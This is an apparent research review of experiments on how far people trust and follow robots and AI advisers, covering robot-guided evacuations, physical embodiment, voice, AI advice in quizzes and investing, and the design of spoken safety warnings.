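Wagner moved to Penn State, where his group went back to running experiments in real buildings. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) describes an experiment in which a robot met participants at one entrance and led them to a cubicle to read and comment on an article. A smoke alarm then went off without warning. In some trials, one robot offered to lead participants to an unfamiliar exit. In others, three robots stood along the route and passed them from one to the next. Participants could also leave the way they had come in.

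Nearly 70 people had taken part when Nayyar and Wagner wrote the paper. They wanted to record how quickly people reacted, how fast they walked and how closely they followed, so that simulated evacuees would behave more like real ones. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) used video of 14 people for the same purpose and built a model to predict where an evacuee would move next. Fourteen people can be enough to model walking, but the study didn't test whether people follow robots they should doubt.

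The most informative results come from *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), which tested 112 people, some alone and some in groups. It reports that 95.28% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the researchers presumably excluded six people from the calculation. On those figures, the lower bound is about 90%, though members of a group influence one another and so provide less evidence than the same number of people tested separately. The three papers have overlapping authors and similar methods, and probably share participants, so we shouldn't add their samples together.

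These trials contradict the simulations in two ways. In the virtual office, only 27% of people followed robots that handed them over, even in the most favourable situation. In the real building, only about five people refused to follow under either method. If only 27% had followed in the real handoffs, five refusals would imply a handoff group of about seven people. In the simulation, leading people also cut evacuation times more than handing them over did, but the real evacuations were quicker when several robots handed people over, possibly because nobody had to walk at a robot's pace.

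The high rate of following strengthens one part of the 2016 result, that people go with the robot instead of returning to the door they know, by repeating it at a different university, with a larger sample and in a new building. But the main figure measures how people responded to an offer to lead them to a working exit. It doesn't show how they would respond to a robot that had visibly failed, so it is better evidence that people comply with evacuation robots than that they overtrust them.

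The newer designs rely more on speech. Wagner's review describes handoff robots that use "arm motions and verbal statements", and a general procedure in which the robot asks people whether they would like to follow it. He also recommends commanding language and gestures. But he reports no comparison between different voices, or between speaking and silent robots, so we can't tell how much speech contributed to people's following the robots.

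### Virtual reality and the missing replication

Wagner's group has also looked for a compromise between online games and staged fires. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system, then still in development, that would put people in a threatening evacuation without physical danger. Wagner hopes virtual reality will be more engaging than an online maze and allow many more variations than a real building. Promising results could then be tested in a few physical trials.

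It is not yet clear how well virtual behaviour predicts real behaviour. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) closely compares the two using a security robot. The researchers measured each person's walking speed and set their virtual character to match, and they gave the simulated robots the same speed and patrol routes as the real ones. The online and physical evacuation experiments were not matched in this way, and they differed in their participants, payment, instructions and sense of danger.

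Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still concludes that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not. The evidence that people rely on robots when they should not remains thin. It comes mainly from the few people who followed a robot after an announced breakdown or into a dark room, and from the simulations in which people were slow to notice a failure or gave a bad guide a second chance.

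Other groups have mostly studied different questions. In his 2021 review, Wagner knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own lab. In that trial, the robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow it, a small fraction of the rate in his own physical trials. The trial tested crowd guidance, so the low rate may reflect the influence of other people more than distrust of the robot.

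In *Nudging or Waiting?*, Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) gave people a reason to delay leaving. Twenty students had three minutes to escape from a simulated school and could earn extra money by collecting items on the way, but would lose it if they didn't get out in time. One robot kept heading for the exit, while another stayed close and waited until the player was ready. The insistent robot worked better the first time people played. On the second attempt, when they knew what to expect, the difference disappeared, and they liked the waiting robot at least as much. This fits the comments from the virtual mall, where people relied on the robot less as they learned the layout.

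Hu's robots gave correct directions, so the experiment couldn't measure reliance on bad ones. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a virtual evacuation study from the University of Bristol, examines how robots should get out of people's way, which is a separate problem. As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the 2016 experiment with a physical robot that makes a mistake and then gives directions in an emergency.

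## Does a physical body add to the influence of a voice?

People can be more willing to do odd things for a robot in the room than for the same robot on a screen. But experiments have found no clear sign that a physical body makes people follow a machine's answer more often when they have to judge whether it is right.

### Presence, looks and voice

Comparing a talking robot with a smart speaker changes at least three things at once. The robot is physically present, it may look human, and it usually has a different voice. *How embodiment shapes trust and engagement*, for example, compares Alexa with Pepper, a humanoid robot that appears in many of these studies. Participants felt that Pepper's gestures and expressions made it seem fairer and easier to connect with. But Pepper and Alexa also differ in their voices and software, so we can't tell how much the body contributed.

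To separate the three factors, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

| Factor | Comparison that isolates it | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | One robot, in the room or on live video | Looks, voice and words |
| Human looks | A humanoid and a plain machine | Location, voice and words |
| Human voice | One robot with two different voices | Location, looks and words |

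A company deciding whether to put its assistant in a robot or a speaker would want to compare the robot with the same voice alone. That comparison measures the total effect of having a body, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the robot's physical presence and how much from its appearance.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

The best-known test of physical presence is reported in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011). People moved books with the help of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. When the robot was in the room, they were more likely to carry out its unusual request to throw books in the trash, and they kept further away from it.

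People watching the video might have misunderstood the robot's gestures, because gestures are harder to read on a flat screen. Bainbridge and colleagues checked this by adding three-dimensional information to the gestures in the video, and the differences remained.

The unusual request to throw books away measures compliance, although it is treated as a test of trust. A person might comply because they assume the robot has a good reason, or because refusing it face to face is awkward. The extra distance people kept from the robot fits the second explanation, since it suggests they were treating it as they would a stranger.

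In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li (2015) surveyed 33 experiments on physical robots and virtual characters. Robots in the room were more persuasive than the same robots on video or virtual characters on a screen. People also liked them more and did better at tasks with them. But when both were on a screen, people responded to a robot and a virtual character in much the same way. A physical body therefore seems to make a difference only when it is in the room.

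Li's survey gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so an experiment in which presence raised compliance by two percentage points counts the same as one in which presence doubled compliance.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) reports that a later review of 65 studies by Deng and colleagues found that a physical body improves people's opinion of an agent and can improve their performance, particularly when the robot acts as the person's superior or subordinate. A robot that tells people which exit to take acts as a superior. *Responsible Personalisation* also describes an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues in which people learned more from a robot tutor in the room than from a virtual tutor or a voice alone, which benefited them because what the tutor taught was true.

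A body can also distract from the words. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) had either a robot or a software character interview people about their health. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the robot was either in the room or projected on a screen, and the character was either on a nearby computer or projected. People spent the most time with the robot in the room and liked it best, but they also told it the least and forgot the most of what it said. Someone who likes a robot but forgets much of its advice will have trouble checking that advice later.

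### Odd requests from a faulty robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether people still go along with a robot's odd requests after it has made mistakes. Participants met a home companion robot that either worked properly or behaved erratically. The robot then asked them to do several unusual things.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as people who met the working robot. A similar gap between stated trust and compliance may have occurred in the smoky hallway of the evacuation experiment. Whether the results of a request could be undone significantly affected whether people complied, so they don't seem to have been obeying automatically.

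Salem and colleagues didn't compare the robot with a screen or a speaker making the same requests, so their experiment can't show that people complied because of the robot's body. It also tested favours more than advice, and a person can do a strange favour for a robot without believing anything it has told them.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to testing belief. One of the researchers, Wagner, also worked on the evacuation experiments. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each image marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

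The robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants were not told during the task which answers had been correct.

In the first experiment, 66 people worked with a life-size humanoid robot in the room and 69 with an animated humanoid of the same size on a screen. People switched to the robot's answer 58.3% of the time when it disagreed with them, and changed their answer only 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

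From these figures, we can estimate that people abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, assuming their first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall. So they had some sense of when they were wrong. But the robot disagreed at random, so it was right in only about 28% of disagreements, and people would have done better to ignore it completely.

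(The second experiment's averages imply the opposite, that people gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report that people held on to right answers more in both experiments, so the figures don't fit together.)

People clearly relied on the robot more than its accuracy warranted, but it is less clear that they were being unreasonable. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time would agree on only about 7 trials in 12, and the robot agreed on about 6, a difference too small to notice in a dozen trials. Participants were also only 55% confident in their first answers on average, so many could have concluded that they, rather than the robot, were guessing.

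### What the body changed

People rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent than the one on the screen (4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale) and slightly more alive (3.29 against 2.98). They didn't rate it as significantly more humanlike or likeable. The body had no detectable effect on how often they switched answers (p = 0.86) or changed their minds about firing (p = 0.996).

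This null result is imprecise and does not rule out a moderate effect. On the usual reading of the statistical model, the data are consistent with a physical body tripling the effect of disagreement on the odds of switching, or cutting that effect by three-quarters.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that being in the room added little because both versions were already so humanlike. I think the difference in tasks is at least as likely an explanation. Bainbridge's robot asked people to do a physical task in a space they shared with it, while Holbrook's gave an opinion about a picture, and being nearby doesn't improve anyone's memory of a picture. Testing this would require one robot to do both tasks, in the room for some people and on a screen for others.

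Holbrook's second experiment kept every robot on a screen and changed how humanlike it was. It had 423 participants, who took part online.

| Appearance | How it responded during the task | Switches when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with gestures | Spoke and reacted to choices | 67.9% |
| Plain machine with cameras | Spoke and reacted to choices | 68.9% |
| Plain machine with cameras | Showed its answer in a text box | 65.1% |

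According to the abstract, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. But they trusted it no more than a plain machine that spoke the same lines, so its human looks don't explain the difference. The cause might be speech, or the way the talking robots reacted to people's choices.

Even that advantage is doubtful. Holbrook and colleagues report that it was statistically significant, but their model also included trials where the robot agreed. The robot disagreed in about 830 trials per group. In those trials alone, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the two plain machines about one time in ten, even if every trial were independent.

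Velentza, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *What Robots Do Matters More Than What They Look Like*, also found that trust depended more on a robot's task than on its appearance. They showed 81 people videos of different robots doing different tasks. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest that people care about whether a machine suits the job. A plain machine with cameras seems well suited to recognising images, but might do worse at judging somebody's intentions.

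People may also be warier of advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality at all, and none wrote of following it blindly. However, they were reporting their own reasons, and Holbrook's participants might also have described themselves as independent.

### Clinicians and patients

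In an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, 17 doctors and nurses accepted or rejected advice from a robot or a computer. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* reports that they made errors at similar rates with both and trusted both about equally, although they viewed the robot more favourably. Error rates are the most important measure here, but 17 people are too few to rule out a difference that would matter in a hospital.

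Some patients may even prefer an interface with less physical presence. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a literature review, finds that people generally trusted text more than embodied or spoken interfaces, particularly in healthcare. The reviewers note that this finding comes from two papers with four authors in common. Another study found that a physical body increased trust in more casual settings. The reviewers suggest that patients may worry about surveillance, while people at home find a physical presence familiar.

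### One robot with two voices

Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Robots’ Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*, compared a natural and a mechanical voice on the same robot. In a pre-study, 60 people helped them choose the most suitable voice of each kind. In the main study, 68 people played the guessing game Battleship with a robot that gave them advice, some of it wrong.

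The researchers measured trust by how often players accepted the robot's advice, which most other researchers would call reliance. They found no direct effect of the voice on this measure. If half the players heard each voice, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Becker and colleagues measured compliance by how long players took to respond, and players did respond sooner to the natural voice. The researchers take this to mean that people were more likely to rely on the robot with that voice, despite its repeated bad advice. But they also report that natural voices are easier to understand, and a player who catches "B7" the first time can respond sooner whether or not they believe there is a ship there. Whether players accepted the advice is therefore the better measure of overtrust.

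A voice may also matter less once people can see how good the advice is. In *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023), teams worked on a puzzle with a talking agent that was either helpful or unhelpful. The agent's voice didn't affect how trustworthy or intelligent people thought it was, and they could tell the helpful agent from the unhelpful one. Three-quarters of the way through, teams did worse with the unhelpful agent, but by the end the difference was no longer significant, perhaps because they had learned to ignore it. Experience doesn't always remove the effect of a voice, though. Torre's investors still favoured a southern accent after 20 rounds of feedback.

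Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* reports that people liked personable AI more but were more likely to obey AI that sounded robotic.

### Robots that run on language models

Most of the robots in these experiments followed scripts. Newer ones can hold a conversation through a language model, so researchers can put the same software in two bodies.

*Does Embodiment Still Matter?* (Biswas and Murray, 2026) compared the robot Pepper with a laptop. Both used the same language model and Google's speech software, and 32 people talked to both. They rated Pepper as more natural and engaging, and all of them preferred it. They also rated its replies as more relevant (p = 0.027), even though the same model wrote the laptop's replies too. If a body makes the same answers seem better, it could lead to overtrust. But the conversations weren't identical, and people who like a robot may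 give it higher marks for everything. The study also didn't measure whether anyone followed the robot's advice.

A body on a screen seems to add less than a physical one. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice alone with a virtual human. On scales from 0 to 10, people rated the voice alone higher on average for both trust (7.5 against 7.05) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). These are averages without a statistical test, and individual ratings varied by far more than the gap in trust, so they show only that the virtual body had no obvious benefit.

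In the pilot study *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), participants thought the gestures and voice of a Pepper robot running on a language model had a particularly strong impact. Some found the robot exhausting because it was slow to reply and they couldn't interrupt it.

*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies of robots with language models, lists overtrust among the field's main challenges. It attributes overtrust partly to hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and inconsistent reasoning. These faults come from the model and could mislead people just as well through a speaker. To find out whether a body makes wrong answers more believable, researchers would have to give the same ones through a robot and a speaker and record which ones people act on.

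### A lively body and its mistakes

Movement can change how people respond to a robot even when its location, looks and words stay the same. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 young men talked with the robot Pepper. For half of them, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for the rest it said the same things without moving.

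Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes three sessions in which a hidden operator controlled the robot. In each session, the robot argued against the participant's choice of survival item for a desert island and criticised how he had ranked five paintings. The researchers counted how often he changed his mind. The robot made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

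The robot's influence fell by more than half in the third session, and ratings of trust fell sharply whether or not it moved. The headline claim that a friendlier robot loses trust faster goes beyond these results. The groups with the moving and still robots differed mainly in brain activity, along with a chain of correlations linking that activity to the hormone oxytocin, lower trust and less influence. That chain comes from an exploratory analysis with about 25 men per group.

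Some of the fall in influence may be calibrated trust rather than a grudge, because illogical arguments deserve less influence than sensible ones. The session with the illogical arguments also always came last, when participants may have been tired of changing their minds. In Salem's experiment, the robot's faults hardly affected compliance, perhaps because they had less to do with its requests, whereas Pepper's fault was in the advice itself.

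### When the voice doesn't fit the body

People who see a small plastic robot have some idea of how it should sound. In *Trust, (Dis)Comfort, and Voice Quality*, the small humanoid robot NAO spoke to one group in a synthetic voice and to another in a voice copied from a recording of a woman. Most participants felt that the humanlike voice didn't match the robot's appearance. The researchers observed unease during the conversations, and in interviews afterwards participants referred to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at something that is almost human.

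A humanlike figure with a mechanical voice can make people uncomfortable. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews studies of the uncanny valley and trust, including one in which people discussed depression with an agent for 15 minutes. Some found the combination of voice and body "weird" or creepy, and one explanation was that less effort had gone into programming it. Trust seems to have fallen only among the people who felt uncomfortable.

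Lower trust caused by a jarring voice wouldn't protect people from bad advice very well. The voice is just as jarring when the answer is right, so it would put people off good advice too. Lower trust might still reduce harm if the system is usually wrong.

Findings conflict on which voice suits a robot. Becker's participants expected robots to sound human and thought the natural voice made the robot seem safer, but most people found NAO's humanlike voice out of place. In Torre's thesis, people generally judged a robot more trustworthy when it had a synthetic voice. There may be no single answer, because the robots looked different from one another and synthetic voices have improved a great deal.

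Designers may be able to make a robot's voice sound less human without making it unpleasant. In *Sound design for HRI* (2025), researchers processed a humanlike voice for an animal-shaped robot until it sounded more robotic, and people still thought it suited the robot almost as well as the original voice.

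## Why do people follow a machine they have reason to doubt?

People over-rely on machines even when the machine has no persuasive voice or body. In one set of 2026 experiments, having an AI tool at hand almost stopped people from answering "I don't know", although the tool was nearly always wrong. In another, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice, even though most of them had said they would rather ask a human. The researchers did not vary voices in any of these experiments, so the results are a baseline for judging whether a voice makes people rely on doubtful advice even more.

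### Five explanations

Ullrich and colleagues point out that people talk to robots as if the robots understood, and feel sorry for them when someone punishes them. If these social habits extend to advice, ignoring a talking machine may feel rude. People may also see the machine as an authority, as Robinette's team suggested after everyone in their 2016 fire experiment followed the robot. Ullrich and colleagues add that people in danger may hand responsibility to a robot because they can then share the blame with it if things go badly.

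The other two explanations don't depend on danger or politeness. People may assume, often reasonably, that the machine has information they lack. Or having an answer may keep them from asking themselves whether they know enough to act.

| Explanation | People should follow more when |
|---|---|
| Social habit | The machine seems more like a person |
| Authority | They think highly of the machine or its maker |
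| Responsibility | The danger is greater and the machine can share the blame |
| Information | They know little and the machine seems well informed |
| Displaced doubt | An answer is in front of them, whatever they think of its source |

### Three good weeks

Ullrich and colleagues studied how overtrust develops over time. They asked 110 people, mainly students, to imagine going on safari for 28 days while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, which meant watching an enjoyable video, and a drive to a village to check on the feeding, which meant watching a dull one. The robot worked until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. If the participant went to the jungle on all three days, the cat died.

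| Time | Trust in the robot (0–10) | Checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 (58%) died. Checking every third day, or about 2.3 times a week, would have been enough to catch the fault, and people averaged that in week 3. If everyone had checked at random at that rate, only about 30% of the cats would have died, so some people must have checked often and many others hardly at all.

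Participants saw the feeding results only on days they checked, so by the end of week 3 the average person had seen about eight successful feedings. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a robot that fails as often as three days in ten. People seem to have counted the days they didn't check as further evidence that the robot worked.

Half the participants had a reason to doubt the robot because they had watched a video of it failing to prepare a meal. Before the trip, they rated their trust at 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who had seen it succeed. After one week, the ratings were 6.8 and 7.6. Which video people watched had no significant effect on the number of checks or on how many cats died (52% after the failure video and 64% after the success video). With about 55 people in each group, though, the results are consistent with the failure video preventing as many as 30 deaths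 per 100 cats or none.

Bad customer reviews had even less effect. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that participants disregarded the reviews because they treated the robot as if they had a personal relationship with it. Ullrich and colleagues also raise the possibility of wishful thinking, since believing in the robot let participants enjoy the jungle. A simpler explanation is that people give more weight to what they have seen for themselves, which is sensible if they have seen enough. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. People might also check more often on a real cat.

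This kind of overtrust requires repeated good experiences. It could affect someone who has used a voice assistant for years, but it can't explain why people follow a robot they have just met.

### An answer instead of a doubt

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people with no such history. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Everyone could decline to answer. Some participants could also consult an AI tool whose model almost always got these questions wrong.

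When the tool was available, the share of "I don't know" answers, which included blanks and random typing, fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
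|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying participants helped only a little. At the rates in Study 3, paid participants would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the tool and about 3 cents without it, while leaving every answer blank would lose them nothing.

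The tool also made people more confident. In Study 2, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without it and 75.9 with it. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically and people still gave almost no "I don't know" answers, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the procedure gave participants no indication of this. Several leading models of mid-2026 often got most of the same questions right, so people used to good chatbots had some reason to expect good answers.

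People paid for accuracy consulted the tool less, on 4.5 questions out of six rather than 5.3 in Study 3. This is harder to reconcile with the information explanation, because if people consulted the tool because they thought it knew better, payment should have made them consult it more. The result suggests that some unpaid participants had accepted answers they would have questioned if they had thought harder. Payment might also have led people to look answers up elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. However, payment didn't improve accuracy among people without the tool in Studies 3 and 4, so looking answers up probably isn't the main reason.

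Another possible explanation is that participants saw an AI tool next to each question and assumed the researchers wanted them to use it. "I don't know" may also have seemed an odd reply to a question the tool had just answered.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with older research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also notes that people often give too little weight to good advice, although they consider an adviser's reliability and access to information. The results may differ because participants in such studies usually have their own estimate to defend.

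*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes another experiment that supports this idea. When advice labelled as coming from AI disagreed with the judgement of the 440 participants, their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. So AI advice may make people less sure of an answer they already have, but remove doubt when they don't have one.

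Errors don't reliably make people doubt a machine again. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect.

### Preferring a human, listening to the AI

If people follow AI because they regard it as an authority, those who distrust it should follow it less. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's in London, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made provisional investments with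 real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount they invested.

In Musso and Kappes's experiments, AI advice changed participants' investments about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful.

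*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024), an earlier report on the project, covers two experiments with 716 people, probably the first two of the three. It also found that AI and human advice had similar effects overall, but people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred. Distrust may therefore make a difference only when it is strong. A Musso and Kappes (2023) poster reports samples of 138 and 578 people, who played 32 and 26 rounds of investment respectively, so participants had many chances to see what the advice was like.

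The City experiments did not test whether the advice was good. They show that distrust does little to protect people from influence, but they can't show overtrust, because some participants may have been right to change their minds.

Other research on financial advice gives mixed results. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, yet most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports that investors preferred human expertise in an experiment with 3,600 Americans, and that people who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts. Labelling advice as human or AI can evidently matter in some tasks.

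High trust doesn't guarantee influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. They also found it more sycophantic, and an adviser that agrees with people has little chance to change their minds. Donations depend on values as well as facts, so people may also have felt that the decision was theirs, however well the chatbot argued.

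### Told about the adviser's interest

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gives the clearest case of people following advice despite a stated reason to doubt it. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. This wasn't obvious at first sight, and people earned more for choosing well (University of Bayreuth, 2026). About 3,700 people took part, according to the German news report *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*.

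A chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. If those effects held in ordinary use, the chatbot would have to be right about 60% of the time to avoid making people's choices worse overall.

Some participants were told that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their decision, and it influenced them just as much. They may have missed the disclosure or failed to see what it implied. But if they understood it, they were relying on an adviser whose motives they had good reason to question. This counts against the idea that people follow a machine only when they think well of its source. However, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, cites a retirement investment study in which people's trust in the firm behind an AI affected how much they used its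 advice.

The information explanation can still account for part of the result. Working out which fund was cheaper took effort, and participants may have thought the chatbot had done the sums correctly even if the bank stood to gain.

### Manners towards machines

In the Bayreuth experiment, human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence than the chatbot. If people follow advice mainly out of politeness, the human advisers should have had more influence. The chatbot may have argued better or at greater length. Cheung's chatbots, for example, offered more facts and justifications than human advisers did.

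People also treat machines differently from humans in ways that a simple social account wouldn't predict. *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, in The European, describes a University College Dublin experiment in which a partner offered participants 10 cents out of a dollar. If they refused, neither side got anything. Participants were more likely to accept when they thought the offer came from an AI, perhaps because they felt less need to punish it for being unfair. According to MIT Sloan, Sussman and Yang found that people generally preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI, but preferred the AI when they had to reveal something embarrassing, which suggests that they feel less embarrassed in front of a machine.

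Human qualities can add to trust. Dolan (2026) reports in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* that giving an AI adviser a human-like name made people more willing to trust its advice in imagined investment scenarios. Researchers running experiments with a German savings bank found that involving a human made AI advice more persuasive (HEC Paris, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive*, 2025). They attribute this to people feeling more comfortable with their decisions.

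The tool in Marcoccia's experiments had no name and gave only brief written answers, so people can stop admitting ignorance even when their adviser isn't humanlike. But the experiments used only text, so they can't rule out that social habits add to the effect when a machine speaks. Of the five explanations, the social one gives the most direct reason to expect a voice to increase reliance.

### Danger and blame

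None of the 2026 experiments put anyone in danger, so they barely test whether people hand over responsibility under threat. Marcoccia's participants relied on the AI less when mistakes cost them money, which seems to count against this idea. However, a fine should make people keener to share the blame, because it raises the stakes, and also more careful, because it makes clear that they will bear the loss themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people over-relied on automation less when they were accountable for accuracy.

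The closest evidence on danger comes from Robinette's online mazes, where people were less willing to accept a robot guide at the start if they thought they were in an emergency. This also counts against the idea that people follow robots to hand over responsibility, but the danger was to a character on a screen. A better test would keep the danger the same and vary who is responsible for the outcome. If people followed a robot more when its operator accepted the blame, that would support the responsibility explanation.

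### Which explanations the evidence separates

The investment experiments show that people can follow an AI's advice even if they distrust AI in general, and can ignore it even if they admire AI. A broad belief in the authority of machines therefore can't fully explain why people follow a machine they doubt, though someone who distrusts AI in general might still defer to a robot labelled as an emergency guide.

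The evidence doesn't clearly separate the information explanation from displaced doubt. Both predict that people who know little will accept a ready answer and feel more confident afterwards. Consultations fell when participants were paid for accuracy, which favours displaced doubt, but only for part of the effect. Telling participants how accurate the tool was would be a sharper test. If participants knew it was right one time in ten and still rarely said "I don't know", a mistaken belief that it was well informed couldn't be the reason.

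The same experiment could test the effect of voice by giving some people the wrong answers as text and others the same answers as speech. It would need easier questions or more reliable advice than Marcoccia's, because text alone cut "I don't know" answers to 1% or 2%, leaving almost no room for speech to reduce them further.

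## What happens when spoken AI guidance concerns safety?

An urgent voice makes a warning seem more serious, but in one series of driving experiments the most urgent warnings didn't prevent the most crashes. Pilots often fail to act on spoken alarms that could save their lives. Voice assistants can also fail to respond to how a caller sounds. In a 2026 test, four leading systems ended a simulated emergency call with a crying caller, although three could reliably detect the distress when researchers asked.

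### What makes a warning sound urgent

In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues (2000) studied how to make synthetic speech sound urgent. People rated the urgency of warning words that speakers had said in urgent, non-urgent and monotone styles. The researchers measured how the recordings differed, built synthetic words with the same differences, and found that listeners heard the intended levels of urgency in those too. They concluded that urgency comes from changes in a few acoustic features, which designers can easily copy. Designers could therefore make a warning about low washer fluid sound as urgent as one about failing brakes.

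In *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings*, Hellier, Weedon and colleagues studied how the speed of a spoken warning affects how urgent it sounds. People heard computer-generated versions of "deadly", "danger", "warning", "caution" and "note" at different speeds and gave each a number for its urgency. The researchers modelled the answers with Stevens's power law, U = k × S^m, where U is perceived urgency, S is speed, k sets the scale and m determines how steeply urgency rises with speed. Doubling the speed would double the urgency if m were 1, but would raise it by only 41% if m were 0.5. In the second case, a designer would have to quadruple the speed to double the urgency, which would make the words too fast to follow.

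A much larger test concerned partly automated cars, which sometimes have to ask the driver to take back control. In *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) had 2,669 people from 95 countries each rate 10 of 140 recordings, most of which said "Take over, please". Faster speech sounded more urgent and commanding, whoever the speaker was. Of the different wordings, "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" sounded the most urgent, and "Could you please take over?" the least.

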